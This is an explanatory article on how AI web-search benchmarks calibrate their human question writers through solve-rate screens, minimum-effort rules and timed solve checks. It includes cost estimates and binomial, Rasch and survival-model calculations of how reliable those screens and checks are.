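# Calibrating the people who write hard questions for AI evaluation: solve-rate screens, minimum effort and timed attempts

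## Why question writers need a sense of difficulty

Annotator calibration, in the making of AI benchmarks, means bringing a question writer's sense of difficulty into line with a chosen target. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers put to AI systems in order to compare them. People write many of the hardest ones by hand, often in teams of ten or twenty, and each member of such a team starts out with a private idea of what "hard" means. Some teams therefore make their writers solve existing hard questions before composing any of their own. (In AI research "calibration" more often refers to whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is a different subject.)

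A benchmark question has a text, which the AI system receives, and a reference answer, which a grader uses to mark the response. Pages or documents provide evidence that the reference answer is right, and this evidence can be elaborate. For *HyperBrowseComp*, a set of 423 web-search questions in 13 languages, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had people submit acceptable variants of each answer, the exact location of the evidence (such as a page number or video timestamp) and a short trace of one route to the solution.

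The writer composes the question's text and reference answer. A solver attempts the question without knowing the answer. A verifier, who has the answer and the evidence, checks that the answer is correct and that no other answer fits. People can swap roles from one question to the next, but writers can't be solvers of their own questions, which makes it hard for them to judge how difficult those questions are.

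A system's score depends on the questions as much as on the system. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, a set of English-language web-search questions, and 45.67% on a Korean counterpart. The model may be worse at searching the Korean web, or the Korean questions may be harder for anyone. Test conditions may also explain part of the gap, since Lee and colleagues allowed ten search calls per question and compared their result with a BrowseComp figure reported elsewhere. Within a single benchmark, Aji and colleagues found that models failed most often on German and Indonesian questions, but they warn that those questions may simply have been harder.

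A paper's argument can depend on its question writers having a sense of difficulty. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the team built the set. Eleven models that score between 51 and 77 on BrowseComp score between 28 and 43 on these. The paper attributes the gap to models answering many older questions partly from memory and using the web to confirm an initial guess. That explanation holds only if the new questions are no harder to answer by searching than the old ones, so the question writers needed to know how hard a BrowseComp question is.

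### Writing backwards from an answer

Writers of web-search questions commonly work backwards from the answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes this procedure for BrowseComp. The writer picks an object, such as a person or a place, selects properties that together identify it uniquely, and asks for the object that has them. One resulting question, about a short-lived 1990s television series, includes as clues an actor born in Tennessee, another who immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

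In an invented example, a writer reads a page of local history about Edda Marsh, a lighthouse keeper who won a county chess title in 1934 and after whom an entomologist later named a beetle. The writer then asks, "Who tended a lighthouse, won a regional title in a board game in the 1930s, and later gave their name to an insect?" The answer takes a minute to check but could take days to find, because a solver does not know the country, the game or the insect and has to pick some long list to work through.

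Lee and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. It makes such questions attractive because they can be very hard and still have a short answer that a grader can mark quickly. But the writer never does the search. The writer of the lighthouse question has read one page, and never had to decide whether to begin with the lighthouses or the insects, or find out how many candidates each list holds. The question may be nearly impossible, or it may take thirty seconds if a newspaper once ran a story about the chess-playing lighthouse keeper and her beetle. Knowing the answer makes it hard to tell which, a problem that testing researchers have studied.

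There is some indirect evidence of how often drafts written this way turn out too easy. In addition to their human-written questions, Lee and colleagues had an AI agent open a web page and construct a question backwards from it, with several rounds of testing and revision. They rejected 168 of the 268 candidates, and for most of those an ordinary web search already turned up the answer. Because a machine wrote these questions, the figure does not apply directly to people. Many human drafts are rejected too, though for various reasons. *T-Search* (2026) describes 324 Russian questions by 15 writers, the remainder of about 1,100 drafts after checks on both easiness and evidence.

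### BrowseComp as the reference benchmark

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, set the pattern for this kind of question. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to politics. In *LakeQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise how people wrote the questions. They began with a known fact and added qualifiers until it was the only answer. They confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the strongest models of the time failed, including OpenAI's deep research agent. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added criteria to make the question harder.

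At first, most systems scored below 10% on BrowseComp and the best reached about half, according to Allabadi and colleagues. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so BrowseComp hardly separates the leading models any more. It is still useful as a reference benchmark, an existing question set whose difficulty new questions are meant to match. People can attempt both BrowseComp and the new questions, and their results do not depend on what a language model has memorised.

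It is easy to overstate how hard BrowseComp is for people. Lee and colleagues describe its questions as ones that people with a web browser cannot solve within two hours. But the solvers in *LiveBrowseComp* answered 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted, although they were allowed more than two hours.

### Where human solving enters

People can solve questions at four stages: before any writing begins, while a writer is drafting, after a question is finished, and after the whole set is finished.

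Before writing begins, a team can set an entry screen, a test that prospective writers must pass to contribute. It may add a minimum-effort rule, which sets how long a candidate must work on a question before giving up. *LiveBrowseComp* uses both, requiring candidates to solve two of ten BrowseComp questions and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Of the four uses of human solving, only the entry screen makes future writers search for answers they do not know, an experience they do not get from writing backwards.

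While drafting a question, the writer can search for its answer. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese benchmark of 289 questions, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) required three keyword combinations on each of three search engines, and sent the question back for revision if the answer appeared on any first page of results. *LiveBrowseComp* extends the test to the first three pages of results, but only for the question's own wording and trivial rewordings of it. Such a test catches answers that are easy to find, but it is weaker against a solver who thinks of a better query than the writer did. In the invented example, searching for the full question might turn up nothing, while "beetle named after lighthouse keeper" turns up the page at once. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues say they do not rely on this test because writers differ in search skill and prior knowledge.

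They added a timed solve check, in which a new solver attempts a finished question within a fixed time. Each writer tried questions by the others, using search engines but no language models, and a question solved within ten minutes counted as too easy. *LiveBrowseComp* gives each question to three solvers for 30 minutes and drops it if any of them succeeds. Such a check sets only a minimum difficulty, so it passes a question that would take 40 minutes to solve as well as one that would take a week.

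Human attempts on the completed question set provide a human baseline, a measurement of how people perform under stated conditions. The result is a solve rate, the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, and it depends heavily on those conditions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, gave six people a hundred questions each, with a browser, no AI assistant and a limit of two hours per question; they solved 22%. Aji and colleagues let native speakers of three languages give up after an hour, and they solved 15 of 30. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), whose questions include images, used participants with PhD-level expertise and stopped them at 30 minutes. The first two figures don't show which benchmark is harder, because the people, languages and time rules all differ, and 30 questions is a small sample. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids part of this problem by testing the same people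 on both BrowseComp questions and its own; they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

### Model failure and soundness

Many teams also test their draft questions on AI models and revise or drop the ones the models answer. Aji and colleagues put 500 questions to seven models without internet access and removed 77, mostly because at least two models answered them correctly. In *T-Search*, GPT-5.4 attempted each question from memory, without search or other tools, then with a single query, and then as a full search agent. If it succeeded from memory or with one query, the question went back to its writer.

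A filter of this kind guards against questions that a model can answer without searching, but it gives little indication of how much searching a person would need to do. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that the model MiniMax M2.5, closed-book, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four tries, though writers had tested those questions on people as well as on models. Data from Aji and colleagues also suggest that people and models find different questions hard. Of the 30 questions that people attempted, people solved 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, but only 8 were solved by both. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share 6.5 questions on average, so in this small sample human success barely predicts the model's.

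Filtering by model failure also makes difficulty depend on the models available that month, and it lowers the scores of the models used as filters. Lee and colleagues kept a machine-written question only if GPT-5.4-mini and a Gemini model both failed it. They report results on these questions separately and give no score on them for GPT-5.4-mini.

Neither human nor model failure shows that a question is good. An unsound question has a wrong reference answer, several valid answers, or too little information for anyone to solve it. Solvers fail such questions however long they work, so unsound questions pass a timed solve check more easily than sound ones. Writing a question backwards from its answer makes it more likely to be unsound. The writer of the lighthouse question knows that Edda Marsh fits the clues, but has not checked whether another keeper, perhaps in Norway, fits them too.

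BrowseComp's questions are hard to check after the fact because its makers released them with answers but without the supporting pages. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a model gather evidence and 14 students check it. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the students, 830 passed. The other 175 may not all be faulty, since the most common reason for failure was that the students could not find enough evidence with reasonable effort. Wang and colleagues had people check 400 questions from the machine-written EvoBrowseComp, for which the evidence was available, and 87.8% passed every test of soundness.

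Several teams therefore test the two properties separately. Zhou and colleagues checked difficulty first, then collected answers from several AI systems and had people look for any that differed from the reference answer but still met every condition. This check removed another 115 questions. Lee and colleagues tested their machine-written questions by giving one solver the source page, to see whether the answer followed from it, and giving other solvers only a search engine, to see whether the answer was hard to find. Verifiers for *HyperBrowseComp* could ask for a "fingerprint", a detail that rules out other answers without helping the search. The paper's example is that the book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats.

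A fingerprint makes a question sounder without changing its difficulty much. The usual ways of making a question harder are riskier, because each change makes it a little more likely that a second answer fits. Zhou and colleagues had writers obscure key words or leave conditions implicit when models found the answer too easily, and the agents behind EvoBrowseComp replace dates and descriptions with vaguer ones. A writer who cannot tell when a question is hard enough has no reason to stop making such changes.

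## How published benchmarks screen and train their writers

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) had its writers solve BrowseComp questions first, to give them a sense of when to stop. Each recruit worked alone on ten questions, using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up on it. Recruits needed two correct answers to pass. They were professional annotators with at least an undergraduate degree, strong English and data-labelling experience.

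The team describes the exercise as both screening, which turns away people who search badly, and training for those who stay. Its main claim is that this training "ensures that every annotator internalizes the target difficulty and question type". The team reports no measurement of this, such as recruits' estimates of difficulty before and after. When the exercise is used to test skill, two correct answers out of ten leave a person's true solve rate very uncertain.

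Much of what writers learn probably comes from the two-hour rule. Someone who leaves every question after 15 minutes learns only that the answer can't be found quickly. After two hours, the same person has probably checked several wrong candidates and found out which clues narrow the list. A writer needs to know this when choosing clues.

### From a seed event to a question

The *LiveBrowseComp* team assigns each writer a seed event, a recent fact taken from one of six public databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. To select these events, the team first drops any whose core facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old. It then scores the rest for obscurity and drops the prominent ones. Last, it removes facts that may still change, such as box-office totals and league standings. For the news database, filtering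 reduced about 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

A film gets a higher obscurity score if it has low popularity, few user votes and no box-office revenue. The score is meant to find facts that language models have not learned, but obscurity can also make a question harder for people because fewer pages mention the answer. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from filtering for obscurity rather than from the writer's clues.

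The team's worked example starts from *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary drama with a British release date of 2 March 2026. The writer receives the film's database page, title, date, genres and running time, and has to research everything else.

The guidelines set three criteria for each question. It must need several steps and several sources, and its answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text. The question must have exactly one short answer, which definitive sources confirm. At least one clue must depend on a fact from the past 90 days, so that nobody can answer from older information alone.

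The first criterion in the guidelines relies on the ten-question exercise. It calls for difficulty comparable to "the BrowseComp questions solved during screening", which would mean little to a writer who had never tried any. The wording is loose, though. A recruit who passed with two correct answers probably solved the two easiest questions, and if they took the instruction literally, they would aim for the difficulty of those two rather than the eight that were too hard.

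The example question asks for the title of a film about diaspora and the search for a home, directed by an artist who also plays the lead. It also describes two production companies behind the film. One is named after a 1970s financial planning method in which every budget starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name that suggests independent film or music projects.

Writers record every page they visit and put together an evidence chain, the set of pages that connects the clues to the answer. The excerpt for this question lists three pages: the film's database entry, the first company's page about itself, and an independent film site that supports the remaining clues.

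It is hard to tell from the question how long this search would take. A solver who recognises zero-based budgeting might try "Zero Based" as a company name and find a short list of its films. Another might start with films about diaspora and find too many to check.

### Checking the film question

A separate team then runs three checks on each question, with three people working independently on each check.

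In the first check, verifiers open every page in the evidence chain and confirm that the answer meets every condition. They also look for rival answers. Four AI models with search tools attempt the question eight times each, and the verifiers investigate every answer that differs from the reference. For the film, the models suggested answers including "The Diaspora Project", "Zero Based" and "Homecoming". If any rival met all the conditions, the team would remove the question. This method misses a second valid answer if no model proposes it, and the team accepts that it cannot guarantee that a question has only one answer.

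Some of the models in the example also gave the correct title, which does not count against the question. *LiveBrowseComp* describes no rule for dropping questions that models can answer, so the only checks on difficulty are the writer's own search-engine test and human attempts.

In the second check, three people who took no part in writing the question or in the first check try to answer it using only web search. They record the pages they visit, their chain of evidence and the total time. If any of them succeeds within 30 minutes, the team discards the question. Having three solvers helps because they may begin in different places, and only one needs to think of the budgeting clue first.

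This check depends on how well the solvers search, since weaker solvers would let more easy questions through. The paper calls both the writers and these solvers "annotators". All the writers passed the ten-question exercise, but it is unclear whether the solvers did.

The check also enforces only a minimum, while the writers are supposed to match BrowseComp's difficulty. Only their own judgement keeps the questions near that level, so their training matters even with a check afterwards.

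In the third check, verifiers test whether the question depends on recent facts. They receive the evidence chain with a date for each page. For the film, the database entry and the independent film site are recent, while the company's page dates from 2020. The verifiers search for pages from before the 90-day window that could replace the recent ones. If they can replace every recent page, the team discards the question.

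After each check, a fourth verifier compares the three completed task sheets. In the example, two verifiers pass the film question for correctness and the third fails it because the company's page returns an error. The fourth has to retry the page and, if the error persists, look for the fact elsewhere before making a final ruling.

The example ends before that ruling and looks more like an illustration than a record of a real case. The rival answers carry labels for six models, although the procedure uses four. The film filter requires at least three cast members, although in the question one artist handles all the performances.

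The fourth verifier's job in the difficulty check is less clear. One success is enough to exclude a question, so three solvers with different results don't really disagree. The fourth verifier might confirm that a solver's answer was correct and within the time limit, but the team does not say.

### What the exercise costs

A third-party annotation company employs the writers and verifiers at about $9.60 an hour. A recruit who solves two questions and fails eight spends at least 16 hours on the failures alone, which is about $154 of work at that rate. The team does not state whether the company pays recruits the usual rate for this exercise.

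Recruits who fail cost slightly more than those who pass. Someone who solves only one question spends at least 18 hours on the other nine, which costs about $173, and writes no questions for the benchmark. If half the recruits passed with two correct answers and half failed with one, each accepted writer would cost at least $326.

The difficulty check is also expensive. When three solvers each use their full 30 minutes, checking one question costs $14.40. At that rate, checking the 335 questions in the final set takes about 500 hours and costs about $4,800, roughly as much as putting 31 recruits through the exercise with eight failures each. The total excludes time solvers spent on questions the team later discarded.

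A well-trained writer could save some of this money by submitting fewer easy drafts. Each easy draft wastes up to $14.40 of solving time. Counting only that time, the exercise would have to prevent about 11 easy drafts per writer to pay for itself. The real number would be lower, because the writer's own time and the other two checks also cost money. The team describes its cost per question as high but gives no figure.

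### What the team leaves out

*LiveBrowseComp* does not report how many people were recruited or how many passed. The exercise worked mainly as training if almost everyone passed, but if most people failed, the finished questions may reflect the selection of good searchers more than anything those people learned.

Other teams do publish such figures. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed a ten-item qualification test for annotators. Another version of the test asked undergraduates to separate well-formed science questions from ones with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. Six of the seven passed, which required classifying at least eight of the ten items correctly. These people reviewed material and did not write questions, but a test of this kind comes closer to measuring judgement of difficulty than a count of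 solved questions does.

It is also unclear whether all recruits for *LiveBrowseComp* worked on the same ten questions. BrowseComp has more than a thousand questions, some much harder than others. If recruits got different sets, someone who answered two correctly might be more skilled than someone who answered four, and the writers might form different ideas of what to aim for. A single set would give everyone the same reference point, but ten questions may not represent the whole benchmark, and colleagues at the same company could share answers.

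The team does not mention whether recruits saw the answers afterwards, which could have greatly affected what they learned. A recruit who spends two hours on a question and fails knows that it is hard, but not why. The answer and its evidence might show that one clue was misleading, that the key page was somewhere unexpected, or that a better query would have found that page in five minutes. Without them, the recruit can't distinguish a hard question from an unsound one. BrowseComp may contain some of each, so the recruit could learn to write vague questions.

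The most useful missing figures are the numbers of questions that each check removed. If writers submitted 400 drafts and solvers answered 20 of them within 30 minutes, that would suggest the writers had a good sense of the minimum difficulty. If solvers answered 200, the exercise would look much less effective, and the difficulty of the remaining questions would be due mostly to the check. Even a low figure would not prove that the exercise was responsible, since the obscure seed events also make questions harder. To test that, the team would need drafts from writers who worked from the same kind of seeds but had not done the exercise.

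### Teaching by instruction and review

Other teams train their writers mainly through instructions and feedback. For *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026), Aji and colleagues presented the guidelines to prospective writers, answered their questions and shared the slides. Each person then wrote a sample set of questions. A core team member reviewed the set and either approved the person to start or gave feedback if it fell short.

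Sample questions test a recruit's ability to write questions, which the solving exercise does not. A recruit who is excellent at finding answers may still write ambiguous questions or rely on pages that will soon disappear. A reviewer can spot these faults in a sample, but will find it harder to judge a question's difficulty by reading it, especially with the answer alongside.

Aji and colleagues chose writers who consistently produced good questions to be validators and check other people's questions. Validators could ask a writer to make a question harder, often after group discussions of the questions written so far. The group's questions became more difficult as it noticed what current models were bad at.

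Writers who attend such discussions learn about the weaknesses of current models, which they would not learn from solving ten older questions by themselves. One disadvantage is that questions written late in the project may be harder than early ones. Another is that what a model finds difficult may not be difficult for people. The team required a score above 90% on an exam from the people who later attempted the finished questions, but not from the writers.

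Writers can also get feedback after they qualify. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark that tests whether long answers are factually complete. Its question writers read guidelines and worked examples, then completed scored practice jobs with a pass mark of 95%. The team then audited 10% of the completed work, accepting or rejecting it with feedback. Such audits can catch writers whose standards slip after they qualify.

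The pass marks of 95% and two out of ten measure different things, so the higher one isn't necessarily stricter. The GAMUT criteria include natural wording and a need for multi-step search. A careful person can learn to apply criteria like these almost every time, but hardly anyone could solve 95% of a set of BrowseComp questions by hand.

### Written rules, examples and expertise

Lee and colleagues put much of their guidance for *K-BrowseComp* into rules that writers could check themselves. The 17 writers included some of the paper's authors and people who had answered a social media post. Each question had to involve at least four successive steps or at least four independent conditions. The answer could not be the title of a page that someone might find without following the intended route.

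One of their questions starts from item 29 in the Korean-language section of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The solver has to identify the literary work in that item, then its poet, then the tenth collection the poet published in their lifetime, and finally the title of the thirteenth poem in that collection. A writer can count these steps without guessing how anyone else would search.

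Two writers are more likely to apply a rule like this in the same way than an instruction such as "make it as hard as BrowseComp". But four steps may take only four minutes if each needs one obvious search. Lee and colleagues therefore encouraged writers to try their drafts on web-enabled models, but forbade using models to write or revise the questions. They also reviewed every item and sent it back if the evidence was missing or inconsistent.

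Their account includes no solving exercise, yet the questions were hard for people. Native speakers with half an hour per question solved only one of a sample of 30. Writers can evidently produce very hard questions without first attempting someone else's, though this does not show that they could match a particular level of difficulty this way.

This approach was also much quicker. Writers from outside the research team received 100,000 won, about $60 to $70, for every 10 to 15 questions. The team estimated that this took about four hours, which works out to $15 to $17.50 an hour and 16 to 24 minutes per question. At this pace, a writer would produce 40 to 60 questions in the 16 hours that a *LiveBrowseComp* recruit spends on eight failed ones. Payment by the question rewards speed, so writers have little reason to add another step once a question satisfies the rules. Hourly pay avoids that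 problem. Aji and colleagues offered a different incentive, co-authorship of the paper for everyone who contributed significantly.

For *BrowseComp-V³*, experts wrote example questions with images, intermediate goals and answers, which the other writers used as a standard alongside written instructions. These examples show what a finished question should contain, but they are less helpful for learning how hard one feels to solve, because the reader sees the answer and the route to it along with the question.

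Zhou and colleagues relied on the writers' existing expertise and describe no entry test. They recruited ten people with master's degrees or doctorates and extensive experience of language models and web search, each of whom chose at least five topics that interested them. Experienced searchers know how searches go wrong, and people who know a subject can tell which of its facts are obscure. But experts may still have different standards. The writers attempted each other's questions in the timed check, but only after they had written all 480 drafts, so anything they learned came too late for those.

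### Timed practice with marked answers

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of practice with feedback, although its annotators did not write questions. It introduces CUBE, a dataset of explanations by people and language models for the answers they chose to multiple-choice questions. The questions covered everyday reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading.

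The seven human annotators first studied a guide with solved examples. They then practised for exactly 20 minutes on each of the four tasks, with at most five minutes per question. They could flag a question as "too difficult" or as "not clear or ambiguous" and come back to it if time allowed. Two of the authors marked the answers and returned them so the annotators could learn from their mistakes. The annotators earned £22.59 an hour, and at that rate the 80 minutes of practice cost about £30 per person.

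The five-minute limit is the opposite of the time rule in *LiveBrowseComp*, which sets a minimum and no maximum. The limit would be useless for questions that take hours to answer, but it teaches people to notice early that they are stuck. Marking the answers also corrects people who are confidently wrong. Without it, they might remember a question as easy.

The two flags also helped the researchers. Annotators kept marking questions as unclear if the wording referred to a video, so Galvan-Sosa and colleagues removed questions containing the words "camera", "video" or "clip" before the main work began. A team that trains its writers on BrowseComp could collect similar information by asking them, after each failure, whether the question seemed hard or faulty. The annotators' later work needed few corrections. The researchers credit the training for this, but they had no untrained group for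 comparison.

None of this practice shows writers how difficult their own questions are. To learn that, they need to hear what happened when someone else tried to solve them. The original BrowseComp procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, gave writers some of this feedback, because they had to revise questions that another person solved quickly. The *LiveBrowseComp* team discards such questions instead, and does not report whether the writer learns how the solver found the answer.

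## What the screen and the time limit can show, by calculation

The *LiveBrowseComp* screen passes anyone who answers at least two of ten BrowseComp questions correctly, so it is in effect a statistical test with a sample of ten. How often a recruit passes depends on their true solve rate p, the share they would solve if they attempted a very large number of such questions under the same rules. Suppose for now that every question gives the recruit the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, and the chance of passing is

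P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The term (1 − p)¹⁰ is the chance of ten failures. The last term is the chance of exactly one success, and it includes a factor of ten because the success can come on any of the ten questions.

| True solve rate | Chance of passing with two of ten | Chance of passing if the rule were three of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 62% | 32% |
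| 30% | 85% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% | 83% |

The screen rejects most people who can solve almost nothing. It is much less reliable for somewhat stronger recruits. A recruit with a true solve rate of 10% passes about one time in four, and a recruit with a rate of 20% fails more than a third of the time. A stricter rule of three out of ten would reject nearly all the weak recruits, but also 38% of those who can solve 30% of the questions.

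The result also depends on who applies. If equal numbers of recruits have true rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, 46% of them pass. The average true rate is 16% among all recruits and 23% among those who pass. About one in five of those who pass can solve no more than 10% of such questions.

A recruit who solves two of ten questions has an observed solve rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were in this range, a result as extreme as two out of ten would not be very surprising. The usual textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this shortcut fails badly on small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Wilson interval here is 6% to 51%, which is hardly more informative.

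Scores on the screen are therefore a poor way to rank recruits. If one person has a true rate of 20% and another has 30%, the first scores higher 22% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Ranking recruits reliably would take far more questions. Twenty correct answers out of a hundred would narrow the interval to about 13% to 29%, but the 80 failures would take at least 160 hours per recruit.

### Unequal questions and unequal solvers

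Some BrowseComp questions are much harder than others, so the coin-toss assumption is wrong, but the error has a modest effect within a single set of ten. Suppose a recruit has an 80% chance on each of two questions and a 5% chance on each of the other eight. This recruit still averages 20%, but passes 75% of the time instead of 62%, because they usually solve the two easy questions. A weaker recruit, with a 55% chance on one question and 5% on each of the other nine, averages 10% and passes 24% of the time instead of 26%.

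It matters more if recruits get different sets. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised in the 1950s to compare reading tests, gives a way to calculate how much. It assigns each solver an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the solver has an even chance, and each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds by about 2.7. A solver with a 30% chance on one question has odds of 0.43. On a question one unit harder, the odds fall to 0.16 and the chance to about 14%. A recruit who solves 30% of one set has an 85% chance of passing the screen. If every question were one unit harder, that chance would fall to 40%, with no change in the recruit's skill.

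A solve rate therefore describes a question and a group of solvers together. Wright (1993), in *Equitable Test Equating*, makes this point about licensing exams, where the share of candidates who answer a question correctly shows how easy it was "this time for this sample of candidates". Wright adds that two tests can have the same average solve rate and still be unequal. Test A has eight questions that 30% of candidates solve and four that 90% solve, while test B has twelve that 50% solve. Both average 50%. Someone who gets four right on test A has probably solved the four easy questions, but test B has no easy questions. Similarly, a score of two correct on the screen can mean different things for two question sets with the same average difficulty.

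This is also why comparing the difficulty of two question sets requires the same solvers, or randomly equivalent groups. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 to 30 after the questions change. The new questions may be easier, the new group may be better, or both. Equal scores can also hide a difference in difficulty. Suppose one group solves 30% of an old benchmark, and a second group, one Rasch unit more able, solves 30% of a new one. The new benchmark is harder, because the first group would solve only about 14% of it.

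Kolen describes three ways round this:

- The same people take both sets, half of them starting with one set and half with the other. Otherwise tiredness could make the later set look harder, or practice could make it look easier.
- Each person takes one set, and the assignment alternates or is random. This halves the time per person but needs a larger sample.
- Different groups take different sets that share some questions. In Kolen's example, one group scores 72% on its own form and 65% on the shared questions, while another scores 77% and 75%. The second group is ten points better on identical questions but only five points better on its own form, so that form is probably harder.

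Kolen warns that the last piece of reasoning is considerably oversimplified and that no statistical adjustment fully removes the difference between groups. Two benchmarks with no questions in common can still share solvers. Masters (1985), in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, compared two procedures for linking 14 reading tests with no questions in common. One procedure used the difficulty of the questions and the other used the ability of the people, and for practical purposes they gave the same result. With hard search questions, the order of the sets matters because one attempt can take a whole morning.

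On its own, the Rasch model cannot give a finite difficulty estimate for a question that nobody solves, because the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. *MathDuels* (2026), which applies the model to AI systems solving each other's mathematics problems, adds a small penalty to keep such estimates finite. The difficulty it assigns to an unsolved problem therefore depends partly on the penalty.

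Solvers also differ in which questions suit them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this in language models by adding a term to the Rasch model for how well each model and question match. People probably differ at least as much. An entomologist might solve the lighthouse-keeper question from the beetle, while a better searcher who knows nothing about insects spends the day on lists of lighthouses. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a programming task that took the code's maintainers less than five minutes took an outside contractor about an hour and a half. A single difficulty score for that task would be inaccurate for both the maintainers and the contractor.

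### What a failure after two hours means

The minimum-effort rule makes failure more informative. Suppose 30% of people solve a hard question within two hours and 70% solve an easier one, and a solver's chance of finding the answer is the same in every minute. After 15 minutes, 96% of people are still stuck on the harder question and 86% on the easier one, so a recruit who gives up then has learned almost nothing about which kind it was. After two hours, 70% are still stuck on the harder question and 30% on the easier one, which makes failure 2.3 times as likely on the harder question.

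A failed two-hour attempt still doesn't prove that the question has no findable answer. Statisticians call such a time censored, because we know only that the recruit would have needed more than two hours, which could mean ten more minutes or ten more days. If the chance of solving the question in any given minute stays constant, someone who has failed for two hours has the same 30% chance of solving it in the next two hours as at the start, and 51% of people would solve it within four hours.

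Leaving out the failures greatly understates how long a question takes. If the chance of finding the answer is the same in every minute of work, and 30% of people solve the question within two hours, those who succeed in that time take 56 minutes on average. If everyone carried on until they found the answer, the average would be about five and a half hours. A better estimate divides the total time spent, including failed attempts, by the number of successes. Three successes averaging 56 minutes and seven failures at two hours come to 1,008 minutes, or 336 minutes per success.

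*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* sets the length of a task from the average time of successful human attempts (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times). This is reasonable when nearly everyone succeeds, but it would greatly underestimate the time needed for questions as hard as BrowseComp's.

Because the screen has no upper time limit, recruits can improve their chance of passing by working longer. If the constant-chance assumption holds, a recruit who solves 10% of questions when spending two hours on each would solve 19% when spending four, and the chance of passing would rise from 26% to 59%. The screen selects for patience as well as search skill. Patience may be useful in a writer, but two recruits with the same score may have worked for very different lengths of time.

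### Three solvers and 30 minutes

The same assumption gives a simple model of the check on finished questions, in which *LiveBrowseComp* discards a question if any of three solvers answers it within 30 minutes. Let r be the share of people who would solve the question within two hours. Two hours contain four half-hours, and a solver who fails for two hours has failed in all four. The chance of failing in one half-hour is therefore (1 − r)^(1/4), and the chance that three independent solvers all fail is

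P(question survives) = (1 − r)^(3/4)

| Solved within two hours by | One solver fails for 30 minutes | All three fail, so the question survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | 97% | 92% |
| 30% | 91% | 77% |
| 50% | 84% | 59% |
| 70% | 74% | 41% |
| 90% | 56% | 18% |

Three half-hour attempts amount to 90 minutes of searching, so in this model the check is slightly weaker than one two-hour attempt by one person. It removes most of the very easy questions, but a question that 70% of people can solve in two hours has a 41% chance of passing. If half the drafts have a solve rate of 70% and half have a solve rate of 30%, the easier ones make up 35% of the questions that pass.

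Adding solvers makes the check stricter for both kinds of question. With eight solvers, only 9% of the 70% questions would pass, but the team would keep only 49% of the 30% questions, which are the ones it wants. A time limit can't separate the two kinds cleanly, because some people find the answer to a hard question early by luck.

The model assumes that the chance of success is the same every minute, that the three solvers work independently, and that they are as skilled as the people whose two-hour solve rate it uses. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

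| Assumption | Survival of a 30% question | Survival of a 70% question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77% | 41% |
| Nobody can succeed in the first 15 minutes | 86% | 60% |
| The first half-hour counts for as much as the next 90 minutes | 59% | 16% |
| All three solvers search in exactly the same way | 91% | 74% |
| The solvers are one Rasch unit less able | 90% | 63% |

A slow start is plausible for questions that need several sources, since even a good searcher has to open and read the pages. Similar habits are also plausible if the solvers work for one company and use the same search engine. Both make the check more lenient. But a question may have a shortcut that people either notice quickly or miss altogether, which would make the early minutes more productive and the check stricter.

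Research on AI agents has tested a closely related assumption about failing during a task rather than finding an answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate then halves with each fixed increase in task length. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and Ord, who wrote the essay, concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

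*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data cannot settle the matter, because a mixture of unequal tasks produces a declining rate even if the rate within each task is constant. The same happens with search questions. In an even mixture of 30% and 70% questions, solvers answer 17% in the first half-hour. Of the questions still unsolved after 90 minutes, they answer only 15% in the next half-hour. The rate falls because more of the easy questions have been solved, not because any question has become harder.

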